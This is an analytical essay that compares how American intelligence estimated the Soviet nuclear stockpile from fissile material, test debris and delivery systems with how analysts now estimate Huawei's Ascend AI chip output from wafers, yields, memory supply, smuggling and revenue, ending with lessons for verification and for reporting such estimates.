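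Analysts can calculate the mass of fissile material in a bomb from its yield and the fraction of the material that split. Splitting a kilogram of plutonium or uranium-235 releases about 17.5 kilotons of energy, so a 40-kiloton fission bomb splits about 2.3 kilograms. If the debris shows that 20 percent of the material split, the bomb contained about 11.4 kilograms. If 40 percent split, it contained about 5.7 kilograms, and the same stockpile would make twice as many bombs.

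Scientists at the American weapons laboratories could compare debris from Soviet tests with debris from American tests, where they knew exactly what had gone into the device. According to Bukharin, this let them determine a Soviet device's yield, efficiency and materials, and up to the 1961–62 test series they correctly characterized many of the most important designs.

The fissile material in large hydrogen bombs was harder to estimate because neutrons from fusion also split ordinary uranium-238, which adds fission products even though uranium-238 does not count as fissile material. The State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27*, a 1963 analysis of Soviet tests, describes a 26-megaton device that still contained a good deal of unburned fusion fuel. The analysts could not reconstruct its design precisely but were fairly confident it involved no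 radical advance.

A test also shows what a country can build, which may differ from what it stockpiles. In 1954 the American agencies had no clear evidence of which types the Soviets would stockpile, so they assumed the weapons would resemble the models tested. After the 1958 tests, they wrote in a special estimate, which the State Department has published, that the Soviets were "certainly" improving their stockpiled weapons. Such improvements can increase the number of warheads even if production of fissile material stops. For example, a thousand old bombs with 6.4 kilograms of plutonium each contain enough for 1,600 new ones with 4 kilograms each.

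In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that confined their nuclear tests to underground sites, and analysts lost access to most of the debris from Soviet tests. Some radioactive gas still leaked from Soviet test shafts, but the Soviets gradually learned to contain it. In a 1965 estimate that Bukharin quotes, the account of Soviet weapon technology was based "almost entirely upon analysis of the tests through 1962" and extrapolation from that analysis.

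By 1986 that evidence was 24 years old. If Soviet designers had reduced the material in an average warhead by 2 percent a year over that period, they could have made 62 percent more warheads from each tonne than an analyst using the 1962 figure would have calculated.

### The table of 1954

The assumed weapon design greatly affected estimates of the Soviet stockpile. In February 1954, the CIA and the other agencies worked out two possible stockpiles from one estimate of Soviet fissile material. The first consisted of 40-kiloton weapons based on principles the Soviets had tested in 1951. The second used boosting, which the Soviets had tested in 1953. In a boosted weapon, a small amount of fusion fuel releases extra neutrons, so more of the plutonium or uranium splits.

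| | End of 1953 | Mid-1955 | Mid-1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unboosted stockpile** | | | |
| 40-kiloton weapons | 180 | 390 | 800 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 7.2 | 15.6 | 32 |
| **Boosted stockpile** | | | |
| 1-megaton uranium weapons | 12 | 34 | 80 |
| 60-kiloton plutonium weapons | 60 | 125 | 235 |
| 5-kiloton plutonium weapons | 190 | 375 | 700 |
| All weapons | 262 | 534 | 1,015 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 16.5 | 43.4 | 97.5 |

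At the end of 1953, the boosted stockpile had 46 percent more weapons than the unboosted one and 2.3 times the explosive power, although both used the same material. By 1957, the boosted stockpile had three times the explosive power.

The 12 megaton weapons, about which the agencies knew least, supplied 73 percent of the boosted stockpile's yield. They used all of the uranium-235, and the agencies' figure for it was only an average of several possible programs.

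The estimate does not say how many kilograms went into each weapon, but physics gives a rough idea. The agencies believed that fusion itself added little to the energy of these weapons, so nearly all of the megaton had to come from fission, which means splitting about 57 kilograms. If half of the uranium-235 split, each weapon contained about 114 kilograms, and the 12 of them almost 1.4 tonnes. (Any fission in surrounding uranium-238 would reduce these figures.)

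The agencies must have expected Soviet designers to use far less plutonium per weapon than in 1949. The boosted stockpile for mid-1957 includes 935 plutonium weapons. By Diakov's later count, the Soviets had made 2.6 tonnes of plutonium by then, which comes to 2.8 kilograms per weapon, with nothing left over for losses or reserves. The first Soviet bomb contained 6.4 kilograms, and at that amount each, the same plutonium would have made only about 400 weapons. The agencies' forecast of reactor power was about right or somewhat low, so they cannot have expected a much larger supply.

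### Counting missiles, bombers and bunkers

The other way to estimate a stockpile is to count the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry warheads. Missile sites, bomber bases and submarines are large, and from the 1960s satellites could photograph them repeatedly. A separate series of National Intelligence Estimates covered these forces. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (State Department, 1963), an estimate in that series from October 1963, forecast Soviet long-range forces about six years ahead.

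By 1962 the nuclear estimates also divided the warheads among delivery systems, which the committee had still been arguing about in 1957. Major William Y. Smith, an aide to President Kennedy's military adviser, summarized that year's nuclear estimate in *Memorandum From Major William Y. Smith to the President's Military Representative (Taylor)* (1962). The figures for mid-1962 were:

| Delivery system | Launchers | Weapons |
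|---|---|---|
| Bombers | – | 800–1,200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 35–50 | 100 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 350 | 1,000 |
| Submarine missiles | 35 submarines | 100 |
| Support of theater forces | – | 2,000–3,000 |

If every missile had one warhead, the total is between 4,000 and 5,400. The theater weapons seem to be a separate group, because their total yield of 70 to 130 megatons averages only about 40 kilotons per weapon, while a medium-range missile could carry 2 or 3 megatons.

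The table lists almost three medium- and intermediate-range missiles for every launcher, so the agencies evidently assumed that the Soviets kept spares for reloading. If the Soviets had built warheads only for the missiles they could fire in a first salvo, they would have needed about 500 missile warheads instead of 1,200. Analysts could not tell from photographs of launch sites whether the spares had warheads too.

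The estimated launcher count could also change quickly. Major Smith reported a forecast of 450 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1964. In a later estimate published by the State Department, the agencies had identified about 675 launch positions and expected 700 to 750 by mid-1964. If both estimates counted the same thing, and the Soviets kept as many spares per launcher as before, the revision added about 700 to 850 warheads.

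Analysts could reconcile the two methods by taking the amount of fissile material as the upper limit, subtracting what the missiles and bombers needed, and treating the rest as available for theater weapons or reserves. Major Smith's memorandum does not explain how the agencies arrived at 2,000 to 3,000 theater weapons, except to say that they had considered "all factors", so the figure seems to be more a judgment than a count.

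The later reconstructions can be used to check whether the 1962 numbers are consistent. If production grew steadily between the dates for which totals exist, the Soviets had made roughly 9.5 tonnes of plutonium and 80 tonnes of HEU by mid-1962. Spread over 4,000 to 5,400 warheads, that is 1.8 to 2.4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 20 kilograms of HEU each. Those amounts are possible if many of the weapons used mainly one material or the other. But this is a weak test, because an analyst who finds too little material for the warheads can always assume a design that uses less.

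Storage bunkers offered a third kind of evidence. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, used declassified satellite photographs to study the large national depots and the smaller ones at bomber, missile and naval bases. A U-2 had photographed one of the national depots, in the Soviet Far East, as early as 1958.

However, the size of a bunker is a poor guide to how many warheads it holds. In 1992, just after Russia brought back its short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics, the general in charge of the depots said that all of them were full. Handler cites a Russian estimate that depots away from the front held between 135 and 220 percent of their nominal capacity. An estimate that treated nominal capacity as the maximum would have missed up to 55 percent of the warheads inside.

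### 33,000 or 45,000

The best-known public estimates of the Soviet arsenal in the 1980s came from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group that relied heavily on data about delivery systems. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* has separate tables of launchers and warheads for Soviet missiles, because by the 1980s one missile could carry several warheads.

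In 1989 the group estimated the Soviet stockpile at about 33,000 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister whose HEU figure also surprised Western experts, said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986. The Los Angeles Times, relaying a New York Times report, said this was 12,000 more than generally believed.

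Mikhailov added that the number had fallen to 32,000 by May 1993. If it fell at a steady rate, the Soviets still had about 39,000 warheads in mid-1989.

| Year | Western estimate of the time | From Mikhailov's figures | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 33,000 | 45,000 | 27 percent |
| 1989 | 33,000 | About 39,000 | 16 percent |

Mikhailov's peak may be too high, or it may include weapons that others leave out. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, gives a peak of just over 40,700, also in 1986, and NTI's *Russia Nuclear Overview* gives about 40,000. Neither figure is a Russian declaration. Mikhailov also said that the stockpile had grown fairly steadily until 1986. He cannot have meant that it grew by the same number every year, because constant growth from the first bomb to 45,000 would mean almost 16,000 warheads in 1962, with an average of only 0.6 kilograms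 of plutonium in each.

If Carnegie's figure is right, the 12,000-warhead difference arose because the NRDC's 33,000 was about 7,700 below the true peak and Mikhailov's count was about 4,300 above it, possibly because he included retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Russia had many of these later on. Handler cites a Russian general who said in 1996 that weapons past their service lives were overloading the depots because dismantlement was behind schedule.

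The missing 7,700 warheads were probably not on long-range missiles and bombers, which satellites could count. The NRDC estimated that about 13,000 of the 33,000 warheads were on those missiles and bombers. The other 20,000 or so included warheads for shorter-range systems, which were much harder to count because many of these systems could also carry conventional explosives.

Assumptions about retirement could explain the whole difference. In a stockpile of constant size, the number of warheads equals the number built each year multiplied by the years each one stays in service. If the Soviets built 3,000 a year, they would have 33,000 warheads by keeping each for 11 years, or 45,000 by keeping each for 15. The NRDC thought in 1989 that the Soviets were rapidly phasing out old warheads, as the Americans had done 20 years earlier.

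Errors in the fissile material estimates did not directly cause the gap, because the NRDC had counted weapons. The comparison below shows that these errors would not have produced a consistent gap anyway. The Western plutonium figure is the best estimate by Cochran and Norris of the NRDC, and the HEU figure is the one outside experts accepted until 1993. The 1986 figures come from Diakov's and Podvig's reconstructions, with approximate deductions for losses, tests and reactor fuel.

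| | Western estimates, about 1990 | Later figures for 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 33,000 | 45,000 |
| Plutonium | 115 tonnes | About 90 tonnes |
| Plutonium per warhead | 3.5 kg | 2.0 kg |
| HEU | 500–600 tonnes | About 1,100 tonnes |
| HEU per warhead | 15–18 kg | 24 kg |

Correcting only the plutonium total, while still assuming 3.5 kilograms per warhead, would have lowered the Western count to about 26,000. Correcting only the HEU total would have raised it to about 66,000. Judged by the plutonium figures, the experts assumed too much material in each warhead, an error that more than accounts for the gap, but they assumed too little if judged by the HEU figures.

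The American arsenal could have served as a check on the Soviet HEU estimate. It peaked at 31,700 warheads in 1966, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Dividing von Hippel and colleagues' figure of 745 tonnes of American weapon-grade uranium by that number gives at most 23.5 kilograms per warhead. At the same ratio, 500 to 600 tonnes of Soviet HEU would have been enough for only 21,000 to 26,000 warheads, but the NRDC had already counted 33,000. Soviet warheads may have used less HEU than American ones, but even before Mikhailov spoke, the mismatch was a reason to suspect that the HEU estimate was too low.

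## What the errors suggest for estimating Chinese AI chip output

American officials now want to estimate China's production of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, is the largest Chinese supplier. It publishes a roadmap of future chips, but outsiders have to estimate how many chips it produces.

The estimate of Chinese output matters most for export controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Bloomberg's report on the decision said officials had considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend 910C chip would reach "a few million" in 2026. Four days after the approval, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about the report and asked to see the evidence.

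Withholding American accelerators slows China only a little if Huawei can make millions of good ones, but a lot if it can't. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

An agreement to limit AI computing power would need the figure too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow limits on total annual chip production, so that no country could build up enough manufacturing capacity to break out quickly.

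### From 200,000 to 1.5 million

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and called the 200,000 figure significantly off the mark. In 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026.

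Others fall in between. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Feith's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, expressed in units of Nvidia's B300 chip.

| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
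|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | Ascends | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascends in 2025; 910Cs that Chinese memory could support in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Bloomberg, from IEEE ComSoc | 910Cs only | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | Ascends | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | Ascends | 800,000 | 2 million |
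| Institute for Progress, from Feith | B300-equivalents | – | 62,000–160,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, perhaps partly because they count different things. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a wire story, quotes Kessler on "production capacity". He may have meant what Chinese factories could make, whereas Patel and colleagues included Ascends with processors made in Taiwan. Estimates for 2024 also differ. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends, mostly of a model called the 910B, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report of 200,000 910Bs.

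Some of the confusion comes from people repeating each other's numbers. McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but the firm's September article gives 805,000. That range is similar to the firm's estimate of how many 910Cs Chinese memory could support in 2026.

The B300 figures look small because, by Epoch AI's numbers, one B300 does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's newer Ascend 950. On that measure, the Institute for Progress range equals 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. A 950 counts as about half an H100, so that is about 1.7 million 950s, still well above the top of the Institute's range.

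Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes a rival to Huawei that depends on the same Chinese factories. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI chip production by computing power, which would put the national total for 2026 at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's own statements do not establish how many AI chips it makes. *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese article in Kiến Thức, reports Huawei's rotating chairman's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but gives no sales figures. Outselling Nvidia there would not take many chips, because Nvidia's chief executive had put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

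### From wafer to accelerator

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut it into rectangles called dies. Tiny defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that works is the yield. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains that an Ascend 910 package contains two compute dies and eight stacks of memory. The stacks are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor very quickly. A factory that runs out of HBM cannot finish the accelerator, however many compute dies it has. The calculation is therefore:

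accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package,

up to a maximum of memory stacks ÷ stacks per package.

For example, 10,000 wafers a month with 80 dies each give 9.6 million dies a year. With two dies per package, that is enough for about 1 million accelerators at a yield of 20 percent and 2.4 million at 50 percent.

Epoch AI's figures allow a more realistic calculation. They put each compute die at about 665 square millimeters in the 910C and 400 in the 950. A standard approximation for the number of dies on a 300-millimeter wafer is

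dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ A − 300π ÷ √(2A),

where A is the area of a die and the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. That gives about 80 dies for the 910C and 143 for the 950.

Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly at a density D, the yield is e^(−D × A). As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The following table shows the annual output from 10,000 wafers a month at that density and two others, if a fifth of the finished packages fail:

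| Yield of phone chips | Yield of 910C dies | 910Cs a year | Yield of 950 dies | 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 130,000 | 13 percent | 910,000 |
| 70 percent | 18 percent | 680,000 | 35 percent | 2.4 million |
| 80 percent | 34 percent | 1.3 million | 52 percent | 3.6 million |

The limited supply of memory sharply reduces these figures. The 950DT, a version of the 950, uses four HBM stacks, so 2.4 million 950DTs would need almost 10 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

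Epoch AI therefore built up its 2026 estimate from memory supplies instead of wafers:

| Model | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile that smuggling in 2025 helped preserve | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

None of these chip estimates draws on the Soviet record. The comparisons that follow are inferences from the two bodies of evidence.

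### Yield and plant efficiency

Someone who knows how many wafers a Chinese factory processes still has to guess the yield, just as the CIA had to guess the efficiency of the Soviet enrichment plants. A wrong guess can matter even more for chips. In the table above, changing the phone chip yield from 50 to 80 percent raises 910C output tenfold.

Wafer supply, the input here, is also less certain than the Soviet electricity supply was. Patel and colleagues estimated the most advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called this conservative. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, puts Chinese output at about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Tom's Hardware describes a fivefold expansion to 100,000, which implies a starting point of 20,000. These figures may cover different factories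 and processes.

Even a perfect count of SMIC's wafers would not show how many were used for AI chips. SMIC makes phone processors with the same family of processes and, according to Patel and colleagues, uses a relatively small share of its capacity for Ascends. If that share rose from 10 to 20 percent, Ascend die production would double without any new manufacturing capacity. Estimates of Soviet plutonium production had a similar uncertainty because reactors could also be used to make tritium.

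Simple arithmetic can catch some mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every die worked. Patel and colleagues probably meant millions per year.

As long as memory is the bottleneck, better yields at SMIC would mostly add to the stock of unused dies. The timing of memory production matters more. Epoch AI treats published forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end rates and allows five months from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of Ascends with Chinese HBM in 2026 from about 960,000 to 240,000. The reconstructed Soviet HEU totals are just as sensitive to the dates of plant expansions.

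Two estimates can also agree while resting on different assumptions. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory would support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. But Patel and colleagues assumed 2 million memory stacks, with eight per chip. Epoch AI assumed four per chip, so its estimate requires only about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for failed packages.

### New processes inside the same factory

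After the Soviet Union switched to centrifuges, analysts could no longer use the old relationship between electricity and enriched uranium to estimate production. Huawei has already made a smaller change of this kind by shrinking its dies, although it announced the new model and the Soviet government did not announce its switch. At the defect density that Epoch AI assumes, the same number of wafers yields about 3.6 times as many 950 chips as 910Cs. Each 950 is less powerful, so total computing power rises by a factor of about 2.3. An analyst who kept using the 910C's figures would have missed more than half of that total.

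A more ambitious change is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other. Kiến Thức reports that Huawei now uses it in a phone chip, and Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with it in 2030. Folding would make each accelerator more powerful, but an analyst who ignored it could overestimate how many were made, which is the opposite of the error with centrifuges. A folded chip may use more silicon, and every layer has to work. At the same defect density, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from two 800-square-millimeter dies would.

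A Chinese machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits than SMIC's current equipment can, would be closer to the centrifuge case. It could greatly increase what a factory gets from each wafer. Epoch AI doubts that China will have one before 2030, and analysts in the Wall Street Journal report expect China to need 10 to 50 years to match existing machines. They may be right, but the industrialists whom General Groves consulted underestimated the Soviet Union.

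American intelligence watched Soviet enrichment plants but missed the factories that made the centrifuges. Today's analysts can do better by tracking equipment orders. Epoch AI found that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. However, EV Group, which makes the type of bonder that LogicFolding depends on most, publishes no financial figures.

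Roadmaps are less useful than they seem because they change. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has split the Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the training version forward by three quarters. Any forecast for 2027 that uses the earlier schedule now has the wrong mix of chips.

### Memory as a ceiling

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues treated HBM much as American analysts had treated uranium ore in the 1940s. They predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 and its production would fall. They knew Huawei could use slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for the leading language models.

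Huawei used the slower memory anyway, much as the Soviets had accepted poorer ore. It designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the prompt. This stage depends less on memory speed. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

The forecast of how many chips Chinese HBM could support still looks good because it is close to Epoch AI's later figure. The total differs because Huawei had a second kind of memory and, in Epoch AI's model, more foreign HBM than Patel and colleagues expected. The year isn't over, though, so 1.5 million is still a forecast.

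A shortage can also limit the performance of chips even when it does not limit their number. Uranium from poor ore is as good as uranium from rich ore once it is separated and enriched, but Huawei's 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so the shortage still limits what customers can do with the additional chips.

It would also be a mistake to assume that the manufacturing equipment available today sets a permanent maximum on output. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies stockpiled tools before restrictions took effect and bought others from Japan and the Netherlands. According to the Wall Street Journal report, Chinese manufacturers now plan to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, though the plan may fail.

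### What remains after subtraction

Analysts can try to estimate how many Ascend dies SMIC has made by subtracting those made abroad from the total, using the same approach as the krypton-85 method.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues count 1.3 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025 together. If a 910B has one compute die and a 910C has two, and a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei needed roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. TSMC's dies would have covered all of them without any from SMIC.

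The subtraction does not prove that SMIC made no dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would go unused until memory was available. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. The number of finished Ascends is compatible with both views, and the krypton balance for the 1950s was no more informative.

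Smuggling makes it hard to estimate China's total computing power. Epoch AI, in an estimate cited by Feith, found that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

Legal imports are better known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. But newer sales are harder to count. In July 2026 Kessler confirmed that Chinese firms had bought some H200s but did not say how many, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). The same week, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter warning that a gap in the rules might be letting an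 "unknown number" of advanced chips through.

Scientists could measure the total amount of krypton in the air, but nobody has an independent measurement of all the AI chips in China, so analysts have to add up the sources instead. Adding avoids the way subtraction magnifies errors, but it leaves analysts without a measured total to check whether they have missed a source.

### Sales, teardowns and trade records

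Huawei sells its chips, so analysts can check production estimates against its revenue, which they could never do for Soviet uranium. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If it had sold only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, its average revenue per chip would have been $37,500, close to the $40,000 price that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. The average would have been $18,750 at 400,000 chips and about $9,400 at 800,000.

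The check is therefore evidence against the Commerce Department's figure, at least as a count of everything Huawei sold. The average price is unknown, and the revenue may include other equipment or chips from the previous year's stock, so the check can't be used to choose between 400,000 and 800,000.

Anyone who obtains an Ascend chip can take it apart, whereas the United States never had a finished Soviet bomb to open and learned about the bombs from their debris. TechInsights, a Canadian company, examined the 910C and found parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, as the House Select Committee on China noted in its letter. A teardown shows the size and origin of the dies, but a few samples cannot show how many chips came from each factory.

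Foreign trade also provides evidence. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million HBM stacks that Samsung supplied to China, including 7 million in the month after export controls were announced but before they were enforced. Two of Samsung's distributors publish their monthly revenue, and Epoch AI used unusual increases in that revenue to estimate how much HBM they had smuggled. It assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and called the result highly speculative.

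On the other hand, making AI chips releases no gas like krypton-85 that would reveal the combined output of all factories. A factory's electricity use doesn't reveal its AI chip output either, because the same factory can make phone chips.

Accelerators also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas uranium that the Soviets enriched in 1955 could still go into a warhead in 1985. McGuire expects the performance of Nvidia's best chips to rise from five times that of Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027. An error about chips made several years ago therefore matters less than an old error about plutonium did, but analysts have less time to correct an error about this year's production before it affects policy.

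Accelerators also vary in quality. A kilogram of 90-percent uranium is the same whichever plant made it, but the performance of two accelerators can differ by a factor of ten or more. No single unit solves this problem, because the conversion depends on which measure is used. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory equal about 120,000 H100s in arithmetic and about 300,000 in memory bandwidth. Performance in use can be lower than either figure. On paper a 910C has nearly 80 percent of an H100's computing power, but McGuire writes that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60 percent as well.

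### What inspections could add

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements had no known major failures, although earlier, weaker ones did. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear plants repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments managed in the nuclear case. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand later.

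His conclusion depends on inspectors having access to the chips, so it does not show that outsiders can count Chinese production accurately. The failures he describes are more like the problem of counting from a distance, and they suggest that a treaty based on declared factories would still need intelligence about undeclared ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspectors and cameras inside chip factories, interviews with employees, and records that follow components along the supply chain. Inspectors could compare these records with the factory's claimed capacity and directly learn the yield, the figure outsiders find hardest to obtain. The 2025 draft treaty would stop AI chip production at any factory where monitoring was not feasible.

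One objection is that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behavior before it happens. This is a serious problem for rules about what AI systems may do, but it matters less for counting chips, which are physical objects. Even a correct count, however, would not show how owners were using their chips.

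The chips could also be hard to identify. According to the draft treaty, it is hard to tell what a chip can do from its appearance, and the definition of an AI chip is left to an annex. Baker adds that governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority, so they may not accept inspections as costly as those for nuclear weapons. Chinese firms that bought H200s had to agree to inspections, according to FDD, but Kessler did not say whether any had taken place.

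### How to report the estimates

The Soviet record supports giving separate ranges for the input and the conversion factor. An estimate of Ascend production should have one range for wafers, another for the share that goes to Ascends and a third for yield, with the same ranges for memory. Readers could then see which range affects the total most. They cannot do this with the American agencies' HEU total for 1961, because it survives only as a single figure.

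An estimate of chip output should specify whether it counts dies or packaged accelerators. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal later reported 1.5 million chips. The numbers look almost the same, but with two dies in each package, 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 accelerators. An estimate should also specify whether it means capacity, production or sales, and whether it includes chips with foreign dies or memory.

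Analysts who rely on a ceiling should also publish an estimate of output if that ceiling doesn't hold. Epoch AI comes close by listing each source of memory separately, so a reader who doubts the smuggling figure can subtract those 80,000 chips and keep the rest. Analysts should also date their conversion factors, because a yield or die size that was right for the 910C is wrong for the 950.

Analysts should say where their evidence overlaps. Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million matches the Wall Street Journal's. But half of Epoch's total comes from a press report that Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PRs, and the Journal's report contains nearly the same figure for the 950. If both reports come from the same Huawei plan, the match is much weaker evidence than a match between two independent estimates would be.
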